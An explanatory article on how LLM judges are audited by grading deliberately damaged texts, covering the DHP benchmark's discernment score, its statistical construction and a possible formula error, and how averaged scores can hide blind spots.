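# Average and worst-case scores for LLM judges tested on different kinds of errors

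## How LLM judges are tested with deliberately damaged text

An LLM judge, also called an evaluator, is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that grades text. The user gives it a text, usually with the question or document it responds to, and a prompt that explains what to look for. The judge returns a verdict. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a workbench for auditing judges, distinguishes three forms of verdict: pass or fail, a score on a scale, and a choice between two answers to the same question.

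LLM judges became common because human graders are slow and expensive, and because early results looked good. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), like other papers, cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It adds that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise.

In 2026, developers rely on LLM judges for benchmarks, safety grading and training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives examples of the first two. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a model drafts legal work from a folder of documents, and a judge marks the draft pass or fail on a list of expert-written criteria (a median of 56 per task). For safety, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model in which one model probed another's behavior in simulated scenarios,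 and a separate judge scored that behavior on several dozen dimensions.

In training, the judge's score becomes the reward that the model learns to increase. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. A judge can also fail by scoring responses too uniformly. The training method in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares several responses to one query, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response receives the same reward.

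An error in the judge therefore ends up in a ranking, a safety report or a trained model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts and found them generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with explicit harms such as violence. Adding more judges does not fully solve the problem. *VoirDire* (2026) points out that several judges may agree because they share a bias toward long or neatly formatted answers.

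### Agreement with human raters

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its grades with those of people. For *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning, expert annotators and three models scored the same 100 responses. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.68 for Gemini-3-pro. GPT-5 became the main judge, although with only 100 responses its 0.05 lead over Qwen3-Max could easily be chance. Sometimes judges are compared with stronger models instead of people. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes choosing a training grader based on its correlation with the majority judgments of three frontier models.

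Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object to this approach in *DHP Benchmark* (DHP stands for Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation), published in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their objection concerns response style, a survey research term for a person's consistent manner of answering questions, regardless of topic. For example, one teacher gives most essays a 4 or a 5, while another seldom goes above 3, even if both would rank the essays in the same order. Age, personality and cultural background all affect these habits. Since a benchmark often depends on a handful of experts, a judge can get a high agreement score partly by sharing those experts' habits.

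In one example, five models from 2023 and 2024 graded human-written summaries of news articles, then graded the same summaries with some of the names replaced by invented ones. All five gave the altered versions lower grades. Llama3, Mistral and Qwen went from high grades to moderate ones, while GPT4-Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate grades to much lower ones. Compared with an expert who grades generously, GPT4-Turbo would look too harsh, even though it lowered its grades for the invented names as the other models did.

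This undermines agreement as a test less than Wang and colleagues suggest, at least for correlation. Pearson's correlation, the most common measure, stays the same if a judge marks everything one point lower or squeezes all its grades evenly into a narrower range. Grading style does harm when it bunches grades at one end of the scale, so that good and very good texts both receive a 5, or when testers compare raw grades. Some of that harm can be repaired. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a stable ratio between human and judge scores on most of its metrics, and for those a simple correction factor can convert one into the other. The objection is still a good reason to want another kind of test that, unlike agreement, needs no human grades.

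### The perturbation test

A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to a text. Most of the perturbations described below make the text worse. Testers damage a good text and expect a competent judge to give the damaged copy a lower grade.

Suppose a newspaper article reports a council's plans for a bridge, and someone summarizes it as "Leeds council will close the Mill Street bridge in March. Repairs will take six months." Wang and colleagues would use this summary to test an LLM judge as follows.

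1. The tester keeps the original summary, which should be good to begin with, and makes a copy.
2. The tester damages the copy in one known way. Here, the Mill Street bridge becomes the "Vorran Street bridge", a name that appears nowhere in the article.
3. The judge receives the article and the original summary, and grades the summary from 1 to 5 on a criterion such as consistency, meaning agreement with the article. It does this five times, and the tester takes the average.
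4. In a separate grading, the judge receives the article and the damaged copy. It does not receive the original summary, so it has nothing to compare the copy with except the article.
5. The tester checks whether the grade fell.

If damaging the text lowers one judge's grade from 4.8 to 3.9 and another's from 3.5 to 2.6, the generous judge and the strict judge have done equally well, because only the difference counts. A judge that gives 4.8 both times has failed on this item, however closely its grades match an expert's elsewhere.

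A single summary is weak evidence because a judge's grades vary. Wang and colleagues used 100 texts from each dataset, applied a statistical test to the paired grades, and converted the results into a "discernment score" for each kind of damage. A simpler measure is the detection rate, the share of damaged texts that a judge scores lower than the originals.

The same idea works for judges that choose between two answers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) shows the judge the original and the damaged copy side by side and asks which is better, so the correct choice is known in advance. Each pair appears in both orders because some judges favor whichever answer comes first.

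These tests work only if the damage is real. If the "invented" street name is another name for the same street, a judge is right to keep its grade, but the test wrongly counts this as a failure. Wang and colleagues told GPT4-Turbo to change the names while keeping the summary grammatical and its main points intact. This makes the errors subtle, but some may hardly matter. Hassell and colleagues use a separate model to check each altered text and discard those that lack the intended fault, though that model can also make mistakes.

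### Scores that should fall and scores that should not

Testing with altered text is older than LLM judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models in general. They borrowed from software engineering, where testers try out a program's individual functions without looking at its code. They argued that a single aggregate accuracy score makes it hard to find where a model fails.

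CheckList includes invariance tests, where a change to the input should leave the output the same, and directional tests, where the change should move the output in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues applied both to programs that classify the sentiment of airline tweets. Swapping one place name for another should not alter the sentiment, but Google's commercial service failed this test 20.8% of the time. Adding a hostile sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the sentiment more positive, but the same service failed this test 34.6% of the time.

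Whether a change belongs in a test where the score should fall or one where it should stay the same depends on the task. A typo or a different name shouldn't change a sentiment classifier's output. A judge of summaries should lower its grade for either one, because a typo is a flaw in fluency and a wrong name is a factual error. Changes in length are harder to classify. In a demonstration by Hassell and colleagues, the planning software left them out of the unchanged-score tests because the rubric explicitly rewarded depth.

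A thorough audit needs both damaging and harmless edits, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same grade will pass almost every test in which the score should stay the same but miss most of the damage. Hassell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chat conversations. Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest, changing its verdict after fewer than 3% of harmless edits, but it also detected the least damage, at 47% to 53% depending on which model made the damaged texts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected the most, at 65% to 69%, but also changed its verdict most often after harmless edits, at about 12%. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses an even purer unchanged-score test, giving a judge two identical answers and checking that it declares a tie.

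The DHP benchmark tests only whether a judge lowers its score when text is damaged. It does not measure how often the judge would also mark down a harmless paraphrase.

### From text metrics to LLM judges

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, adapted CheckList from testing models that classify text to testing metrics that grade computer-generated text (NLG stands for natural language generation). The metrics were mostly formulas, such as BLEU, and small models that predate LLM judges and typically give a text one overall score. Sai and colleagues thought one score was not enough, because people's ratings of the same text on different criteria, such as fluency and coverage, often correlated only weakly, so a metric that tracked one criterion could easily miss another.

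One study tested 25 metrics using 34 templates for altering text, which covered 18 criteria and six tasks. One template turns "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic." The new sentence is just as fluent but false, so a metric that measures correctness should give it a lower score. Other templates make changes that should not affect the score, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours".

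Sai and colleagues also measured how far a score should fall. Fifteen annotators rated, from 0 to 10, how badly each kind of change altered a sentence. The researchers rescaled all values to between 0 and 1, then subtracted the metric's change in score from the change the annotators expected. A result near zero means the metric penalizes the error about as much as people do.

Researchers first applied the same tests to LLM judges in work such as the FBI benchmark, introduced in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), and the DHP benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues dropped the human estimate of how many points an error should lose. Their test therefore doesn't depend on annotators' response styles, but a judge can do well by very reliably taking off a tenth of a point for every invented name, even if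 most readers would take off two points.

### Type, level and degree

What Wang and colleagues added was a hierarchy. They sort each perturbation by type, level and degree. The type is the specific way of changing the text, such as adding typos. The level is the size of the unit that changes: character, word or sentence. The degree is the amount of damage, minor or major. For summaries of news articles, the scheme looks like this:

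| Level | Type | Change to the summary | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Random deletions | Removes 10 letters or digits (minor) or 50 (major) | Fixed rule |
| Character | Random typos | Adds 10 typing errors (minor) or 50 (major) | Fixed rule |
| Word | Fictional named entities | Replaces names, places or numbers with invented ones | GPT4-Turbo |
| Word | Grammatical errors | Adds errors such as a wrong verb tense | GPT4-Turbo |
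| Sentence | Reordering | Shuffles two sentences (minor) or all of them (major) | Fixed rule |
| Sentence | Rewriting and insertion | Rephrases a sentence and inserts the new version after the old one | GPT4-Turbo |

An error's level is separate from its degree, so a higher level does not mean worse damage. These summaries average about 340 characters, so a major deletion removes roughly one character in seven and leaves the text obviously broken, while an invented name changes a word or two and the text still reads perfectly well. The label "minor" is also relative, since ten typos in a 58-word summary are hard to overlook.

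The scheme is simpler for short texts. Story endings in the benchmark average about seven words, too few for two degrees, and the translation tasks have no sentence level.

### From a list of scores to one number

Running the test for every perturbation type gives one score per type, and together these scores form the judge's score profile. The profile helps people repair a judge or work around its weaknesses. In the demonstration by Hassell and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every format violation but was much better at catching answers that left a requirement unmet. A developer who knows this can check formats with an ordinary program.

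However, people who rank judges on a leaderboard or choose one to buy want a single number, and researchers supply it in different ways. KC combines accuracy with penalties for bias into a "single rankable number", while Wang and colleagues report an average and a minimum.

The same set of verdicts can produce very different scores depending on how it is summarized. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, where judges grade models pass or fail on each criterion, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 90.81% of the criteria on average but passed every criterion in only 19.09% of the tasks.

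A judge's average and lowest scores may not show whether it suits a particular use. Suppose judge A scores 5 on typos and 1 on invented names, while judge B scores 3 on both. Their averages are equal, and judge B has the higher minimum. But judge A is still the better choice for a publisher who only needs to catch typos.

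## How a discernment score is calculated

The DHP benchmark reduces thousands of grades to one discernment score, D, for each perturbation type. It collects the grades, tests whether they fell, combines the results from different quality criteria, and converts the outcome to a convenient scale.

### Collecting the grades

The benchmark uses 100 references, the example answers that came with a dataset, from each of six datasets. Wang and colleagues favored longer texts, which leave more room for damage. They used the reference summary with the most sentences for each news article, and required answers to be longer than 150 characters and translations to be longer than 300 characters.

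| Task | Datasets | Criteria | Damaged versions of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | SummEval (news), SumPubMed (scientific articles) | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | 12 |
| Story completion | Story Cloze Test | Coherence, consistency, fluency | 6 |
| Question answering | Answer Equivalence | Answer quality | 9 |
| Translation | WMT-22 German to English, WMT-22 Chinese to English | Accuracy, fluency | 10 |

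The last column counts minor and major damage separately.

The prompt defines one criterion, lists steps for applying it, and asks for a score without explanation. Each judge gives 26,000 grades for the news summaries alone, since it grades 13 versions of each of 100 summaries on four criteria, five times each. The published benchmark covers 12 models, from Qwen1.5-4B to GPT4-Turbo. Wang and colleagues later extended it to 19 models from eight families, using the same statistical test.

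Grading each text five times adds less information than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to 0. The five grades will often be identical, so many averages will be whole numbers and many damaged texts will get the same grade as the originals.

### Testing whether the grades fell

Wang and colleagues compare the two sets of grades with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945. It looks at the difference within each pair and asks whether the differences lean in one direction. Here are invented grades for six summaries on one criterion:

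| Summary | Original | Damaged | Drop | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6 |
| B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| E | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| F | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

The tester ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of the drops. Here the total is 20 out of a possible 21, because only the smallest difference was a rise.

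If the damage had no effect on the judge, each difference would be equally likely to be a rise or a drop. Six differences have 64 equally likely combinations of rises and drops, and only two of them, the result above and six drops out of six, give a total of 20 or more. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong when the damage has no effect, is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The test is one-sided, so only drops count as evidence that the judge noticed the damage.

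Because the differences are ranked by size, a large mistake raises p more than a small one. If summary F had gained 1.6 points instead of 0.2, it would have the highest rank, the ranks of the drops would total only 15, and p would rise to 0.22. Only the order of the sizes matters, so dividing all six differences by ten would leave p at 0.031.

With 100 pairs there are too many combinations to list, so software usually approximates the answer with a normal curve. Wang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon function in the Python library SciPy. By default, this function switches to the normal approximation above 50 pairs and discards every pair in which the grade did not change. Wang and colleagues specify a one-sided test but no other settings.

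With averaged grades, a computer may also store two drops of 0.2 as slightly different numbers and give them different ranks. In a four-pair example in SciPy's documentation, this changes p from 0.5 to 0.5625. The documentation recommends rounding the differences before ranking them.

### Combining the criteria

A judge of summaries grades four criteria, so each kind of damage yields four p-values. Wang and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean, a method that Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, developed with genetics in mind, where researchers may run millions of related tests on the same data. For M criteria with equal weight, the formula is:

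p = M / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_M)

Small p-values have the most influence on the harmonic mean. Suppose that invented names clearly lower a judge's grades for consistency (p = 0.001) but hardly affect its grades on the other three criteria (p = 0.4 each). The ordinary mean of the four p-values is about 0.3, while the harmonic mean is about 0.004. Wang and colleagues want this behavior because a judge that lowers its grades for an error on one criterion has detected the error.

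Their other reason is that the four p-values are not independent. They come from the same texts, and a summary that scores badly on coherence will often score badly on fluency too. The harmonic mean is more reliable in this situation than many methods, but it is not perfect. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, calculated how much various averages of p-values, including the harmonic mean, must be scaled up to be safe under any kind of dependence. Wilson, Wang and Rustamov (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, cite a simulation in which a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives allowed 9%. Wilson had already withdrawn a claim in his original paper about how well one version of the test controls false positives, in *Updated correction* (2019). Even with the right formula, a combined p-value of 0.05 therefore corresponds only roughly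 to a 5% risk of error.

The plain harmonic mean also gives credit for lowering the wrong grade. If a judge responds to bad grammar by cutting its score for relevance, the combined p-value will still be small. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a second version with expert weights. They asked ten specialists in language technology which criterion each kind of damage should affect most, and turned the votes into weights. Four votes for coherence, one for consistency and five for fluency become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The weighted formula is:

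p = 1 / (w₁/p₁ + w₂/p₂ + … + w_M/p_M)

Suppose nine experts link invented names to consistency and one links them to relevance. The judge in the example above, which lowered its consistency grades, gets a weighted p-value of 0.0011. A judge with the same four p-values, but with the 0.001 on fluency instead of consistency, gets 0.4.

The weights rest on stronger expert agreement for some perturbation types than for others. For summaries, at least nine of the ten experts agreed on four of the six types. On the other two, no criterion received more than five votes.

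### Converting to D

The last step puts the combined p-value on a scale where higher is better:

D = log₀.₀₅(p) = ln(p) / ln(0.05)

Wang and colleagues treat D = 1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, as the threshold for discernment. Each further point means p is 20 times smaller, so D = 2 corresponds to 0.0025 and D = 3 to 0.000125. The six summaries above, with p = 0.031, give D = 1.16.

### The missing number of criteria

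The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the unweighted score is not quite a harmonic mean. It has 1 on top, where a harmonic mean has M:

p = 1 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_M)

Wang and colleagues' preprint and the published paper give the same formula. In Wilson's general formula, the numerator is the sum of the weights, which equals M when every criterion has a weight of 1. *Haplotype based testing for a better understanding of the selective architecture*, a genetics paper that applies his method, also has the number of tests in the numerator. The weighted version is correct as printed because the expert weights add up to 1.

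Leaving out the factor M makes the combined p-value M times too small. This raises D by the base-20 logarithm of M, which is 0.46 for summaries, 0.37 for stories and 0.23 for translations. Question answering has only one criterion, so its D doesn't change.

Near the threshold, using the printed formula can turn a fail into a pass. For example, if all four criteria have a p-value of 0.2, which is weak evidence, their harmonic mean is also 0.2 and D is 0.54. The printed formula instead gives p = 0.05 and D = 1.

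Multiplying by M corrects for the fact that a judge with four criteria has four chances to produce a low p-value by luck. Wilson points out that when one p-value is far smaller than the rest, his method becomes equivalent to the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The printed formula omits this correction. With it omitted, a judge that ignored the damage would reach D = 1 in 20% of tests instead of 5% if its four criteria always moved together, and in more than 18% if they were independent.

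All this follows from the formula as printed, but the error may be only in the printed formula and not in the scores. Wang and colleagues link to their dataset but don't mention any code, and a program that used a standard harmonic mean would have included M. The raw p-values would show whether the reported scores include it.

### Did Llama3-8B misunderstand the criteria?

The omission affects one of the benchmark's findings. Wang and colleagues compare each judge's weighted and unweighted scores to see whether the judge lowers the right grades. The two scores were similar for most models, but on the translation tasks, Llama3-8B's lowest weighted score was below 1 and well below its lowest unweighted score. Wang and colleagues call this "metric misunderstanding", meaning that the model responds to the damage but lowers the grade for the wrong criterion.

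Under the printed formulas, a weighted score can never be higher than the corresponding unweighted score. No expert weight is greater than 1, so weighting can only shrink the terms in the denominator, which raises p and lowers D. The same limit applies to the averages and minimums calculated from these scores.

With M restored, a judge that lowers the right grade can score higher with the weights than without them, as it should. The judge that marked down invented names under consistency has an unweighted D of 1.85 and a weighted D of 2.27. The printed formula gives it an unweighted D of 2.31, so the weights seem to lower its score slightly even though it did exactly what the experts wanted.

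A judge can show the reported pattern, an unweighted score above 1 and a weighted score below 1, without being confused. If it reacts equally to some kind of damage on both translation criteria, with p = 0.08 for each, the printed formula gives an unweighted D of 1.07, which is a pass. The weighted D is 0.84, a fail, whichever criterion the experts preferred.

Still, the missing M probably doesn't explain the whole finding. It adds the same 0.23 to every model's unweighted translation scores, so it can't explain why Llama3-8B stood out. A real mix-up could also produce a much larger gap. For example, a judge with p = 0.000001 for accuracy and 0.2 for fluency would have an unweighted D of 4.6 and a weighted D of only 0.54 if all the experts had chosen fluency. Wang and colleagues call Llama3-8B's gap significant but do not give its size in the text. If it is much more than 0.23, the model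 was lowering grades that the experts had not chosen.

Even that might not be a misunderstanding. In the survey, experts chose the one criterion that each kind of damage affects most, but damage can affect two. Deleting words from a translation makes it less fluent and may also remove part of the meaning. For three of the five kinds of damage to translations, all ten experts chose the same criterion, so the other criterion has a weight of zero. A judge that reasonably lowered its grade for that other criterion would get no credit for it.

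### Evidence and the number of texts

D measures how strong the evidence is that the grades fell, not how far they fell, and that evidence grows with the number of texts. The table below shows scores for two imaginary judges whose behavior stays the same however many texts they grade. The weak judge lowers 60% of its grades and raises 40%, always by the same amount. The reliable judge lowers every grade, each by a different amount. Both judges grade on a single criterion, and the scores use the normal approximation.

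| Number of texts | D, weak judge | D, reliable judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 2.02 | 26.2 |
| 400 | 3.46 | 51.4 |

The reliable judge's score almost doubles each time the number of texts doubles. The weak judge's score grows more slowly at first, but it rises from failing to passing between 50 and 100 texts, even though the judge has not improved. With enough texts, any judge that leans even slightly in the right direction will pass.

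Wang and colleagues used 100 texts from every dataset, so the effect of sample size on D does not distort comparisons within their benchmark. However, a D from their paper is not comparable with one from a test of 30 or 1,000 texts. The pass mark of 1 is the point at which luck becomes an unlikely explanation for a result from 100 texts, and it does not correspond to a fixed level of quality.

### The top and bottom of the scale

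The 13.6 in the table is the score for 100 drops out of 100, each of a different size. It corresponds to a p-value of about 2 in a billion billion, so the scale extends far above the pass mark.

Scores near the top depend heavily on technical details. An exact calculation for the same 100 drops would give D = 23.1, because the normal curve is a poor approximation for such extreme results. If all 100 drops were the same size, the normal approximation, with its usual adjustment for ties, would give 17.8. A judge that caught every damaged text could therefore score 13.6, 17.8 or 23.1. A difference of a few points between scores this high may reflect ties and software more than differences between the judges.

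At the other end of the scale, scores are close together even when judges differ greatly. A judge whose grades rise and fall equally often has p = 0.5 and D = 0.23. A judge that consistently prefers the damaged text has p close to 1 and D close to 0. The second judge is much worse, since its grades would steer people toward bad text, but its score is only about 0.23 lower. This is because a one-sided test measures only evidence that grades drop, so a strong preference for damaged text counts as little more than a lack of evidence.

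The missing M would also raise this minimum. With four criteria, the printed formula would give an unweighted D of about 0.46 to a judge that preferred the damaged text on all of them.

If a judge gives every text the same grade, all 100 differences are zero, and SciPy's normal approximation with its default settings returns no p-value. The tester then has to decide what score to record. Wang and colleagues do not mention this case, and it may never have come up in their tests.

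### The detection rate as an alternative

The detection rate, the share of damaged texts that score lower than the originals, avoids some of these problems. It runs from 0% to 100%, and testing more texts makes it more precise but doesn't raise it. If a judge detects the damage in 60 of 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 400 texts at the same rate, it is about 5 points.

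The two measures can disagree sharply. These are the results for six patterns of grades on 100 texts, again with one criterion:

| What happens to the grades | Detection rate | D |
|---|---|---|
| All fall, by different amounts | 100% | 13.6 |
| 60 fall and 40 rise, all by the same amount | 60% | 1.26 |
| 50 fall and 50 rise, all by the same amount | 50% | 0.23 |
| 5 fall and 95 stay the same | 5% | about 1.2 |
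| None change | 0% | undefined |
| All rise | 0% | about 0 |

The judge that misses 95 of the 100 damaged texts passes the DHP threshold. The software discards the pairs whose scores didn't change, which leaves five differences, all of them drops. If drops and rises were equally likely, all five would be drops one time in 32, which gives p = 0.031 and D = 1.16. The normal approximation gives a slightly higher D. Five drops and no rises are fair evidence that the judge sometimes notices the damage, but few people would want a judge that notices it only one time in 20. Something like this could happen in practice, because grades at temperature 0 probably include many ties.

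The detection rate has the opposite weakness. The judge whose grades move at random scores 50%, while the judge that reacts rarely but always in the right direction scores 5%. Testers can guard against this by having the judge grade the undamaged texts again and counting how often those grades fall by chance.

Like D, the detection rate cannot distinguish a judge that never reacts from one that always prefers the damaged text, since both score 0%. To tell them apart, a tester needs to count the grades that rose as well as those that fell. Neither D nor the detection rate measures how many points a judge deducts for an error, so the tester also needs the average drop. All of these figures can be calculated from the grades that the DHP benchmark already collects.

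## What an average over perturbations hides

The plain average of a judge's score profile is the mean over all perturbation types, counting each type once. With P types and discernment scores D₁ to D_P, the formula is:

average D = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_P) / P

Anyone who rates a judge by this number assumes that strength on one type makes up for weakness on another.

The two judges in the table below are imaginary. The nine error types they are tested on follow the question-answering task in the DHP benchmark, with minor and major damage counted as separate types.

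| Level | Damage to the answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Deletions, minor | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Character | Deletions, major | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Character | Typos, minor | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Character | Typos, major | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Word | Invented names, minor | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Word | Invented names, major | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Word | Grammatical errors, minor | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Word | Grammatical errors, major | 4.0 | 5.0 |
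| Sentence | Answer to a different question | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| | Plain average | 3.67 | 4.33 |

Judge A scores below the pass mark of 1 on minor deletions and minor invented names, while judge B passes on every type of error. From the averages alone, A looks like a slightly weaker judge with no particular faults, because its average is more than three times the pass mark and only two-thirds of a point below B's.

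### When an average is the right summary

An average uses all the grades the testers collected, and it is steadier than any single score. If nine scores each varied independently by about 0.6 from one set of texts to the next, their average would vary by only about 0.2. The actual gain in steadiness is smaller, because all nine scores depend on the same 100 original texts. If a judge happens to grade those originals generously, all nine scores rise together.

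A weighted average can also predict how many errors a judge will catch, if the user knows the mix of errors. Suppose a judge detects 90% of typos and 30% of invented names, and a publisher's texts contain 90 typos for every 10 invented names. The judge will catch 81 of the typos and 3 of the invented names, or 84% of the errors. The plain average of the two rates, 60%, would be the right prediction only if the two kinds of error were equally common. Even then, it would treat a missed typo as just as serious as a missed invented name.

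In real use, some types of error can be much more common than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check clinical notes drafted by AI from a conversation between doctor and patient. Published audits found that the most common error in such notes is omitting something that came up in the conversation. The study compared the scores of flawed notes with those of error-free versions, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A test with four kinds of added or altered content and one kind of omission would give omissions a fifth of the weight. The DHP benchmark's summary tests give omissions no weight, because none of their six error types is designed to remove a fact.

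Unlike a detection rate, which is the number of errors caught per hundred, D has no clear unit. Even a user who knows the exact mix of errors therefore cannot work out from an average D how many the judge will miss.

### Why averaging D is especially forgiving

D is a logarithm of a p-value, and averaging logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a geometric mean:

average D = log₀.₀₅ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_P)^(1/P)]

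The geometric mean, in square brackets, is the Pth root of the product of all P p-values, which puts it on the same scale as a single p-value. For Judge A, it is about 0.000017.

No p-value can make this product larger, because none is greater than 1, but one extremely small p-value can make it billions of times smaller. D has the same imbalance. On any one type, a judge can fall at most 1 point below the pass mark, but a judge that lowers its grade for all 100 damaged texts scores at least 13.6, which is more than 12 points above the mark and enough to offset a dozen complete failures.

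A judge that scored 13 on one type of perturbation and 0 on the other eight would average 13/9, or 1.44. It would pass even though it consistently preferred the damaged text on those eight types.

Judge A is a milder case. Its score of 13.0 for spotting an answer to a different question makes up 39% of its total. If that score dropped to 7.0, the evidence that the judge spots this error would still be overwhelming, with a p-value below one in a billion, but its average would drop from 3.67 to 3.00. Raising both of its failing scores to 1.0 would matter far more to most users but add only 0.09 to the average.

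Averaging the p-values themselves widens the gap between the two judges from 0.67 to 1.69, because large p-values dominate an ordinary mean. Judge A's mean p-value is 0.047, which converts to a D of 1.02, so it barely passes. Judge B's is 0.0003, which converts to 2.71. Both calculations use the same scores, so how much a failure lowers a judge's average depends on the scale used.

### What a passing average proves

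For a single type, a D of 1 corresponds to p = 0.05. An average D of 1 does not mean the same thing, because the geometric mean of several p-values is not necessarily a valid p-value.

Vovk and Wang show that multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72) makes it valid however the tests are related. A smaller factor is enough for two or three tests, but the difference is negligible for five or more. The factor e also works when tests are weighted unequally, so it covers the averages in the DHP benchmark, which give each perturbation level the same total weight.

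Multiplying by e raises the pass mark for an average from 1 to 1.33:

1 + 1/ln(20) = 1.33

Without the correction, a judge that noticed no damage could, in the worst case, average 1 or more in 13.6% of tests instead of 5%. The correct pass mark depends on how closely the nine p-values are related. It would be 0.54 if they were independent, by Fisher's method, and exactly 1 if they were always identical. The p-values in the DHP benchmark are related because they share the same originals, but nobody has measured how closely, so 1.33 is a cautious choice.

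The judge with one score of 13 and eight scores of 0 averages 1.44, which still passes under the higher pass mark. This is statistically correct. Vovk and Wang's method is for several tests of a single hypothesis, and the only hypothesis that all nine tests share is that the judge notices none of the nine kinds of damage. A judge that clearly notices one kind proves this false. A passing average therefore supports the claim that the judge notices at least one kind of damage, but it does not show that the judge notices most or all of them.

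### The averages in the DHP benchmark

Wang and colleagues report that most of their averages are above 1 and conclude that most of the models can detect differences in quality. The exceptions were Vicuna1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B on translations from Chinese to English, possibly because these models are weaker in languages other than English. GPT4-Turbo scored highest on nearly every task. Among the models with downloadable weights, Wang and colleagues recommend Vicuna1.5-13B and Llama3-70B. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, though Qwen1.5-4B beat Qwen1.5-7B on translation.

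An average above 1 is easy to reach. In a plain average, a score of 13.6 contributes 1.13 points when there are 12 perturbation types, as for summaries, and 2.27 when there are six, as for stories. That one score is enough to pass any of the benchmark's tasks, even if every other score is 0.

Some types of error also look easy to detect. One of the nine tests for question answering replaces the answer with the answer to another question, and one of the six tests for stories replaces the ending with another story's ending. Models did best on the story task, perhaps partly because it includes easy errors like this one.

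As Judge A shows, a high average doesn't mean that a model can generally identify problems "regardless of the specific type of perturbation", although Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of this. The averages are more useful for comparing models, since every model was tested on the same perturbed texts, but even a clear lead could come from one or two types of perturbation.

### An overall rate of 68.9% with a blind spot

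An average of detection rates is less vulnerable to a single huge score, since no error type can contribute more than 100%. It can still hide a complete failure on one type, as an audit by Hassell and colleagues shows.

Their workbench, MAWILE, can alter the judge's prompt, its rubric, the question or the answer. It comes with 16 kinds of harmless edit and seven kinds of damage:

- adding a requirement to the question that the answer does not meet
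- cutting off the last part of the answer
- breaking a format requirement
- inserting an unsupported claim
- inserting a factual or reasoning error
- removing content that the question asked for
- replacing the answer with an unnecessary refusal

Hassell and colleagues tested three judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. On MT-Bench, the judges graded conversations from 1 to 10. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they marked solutions as correct or incorrect. On a third dataset, Search Arena, they chose between two answers. Hassell and colleagues did not use damage on Search Arena because making one answer worse does not necessarily make it the worse of the two.

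For each dataset, a planning model chose which kinds of edit to use. Two other setups then differed only in the model that wrote the edits, Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3. These are the detection rates:

| Dataset | Judge | Damage by Qwen 3.8 Max | Damage by Kimi K3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% | +2.5 |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% | +3.5 |
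| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% | +5.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.1% | 54.9% | +13.8 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.6% | 67.6% | +19.0 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 10.0% | 9.2% | −0.8 |

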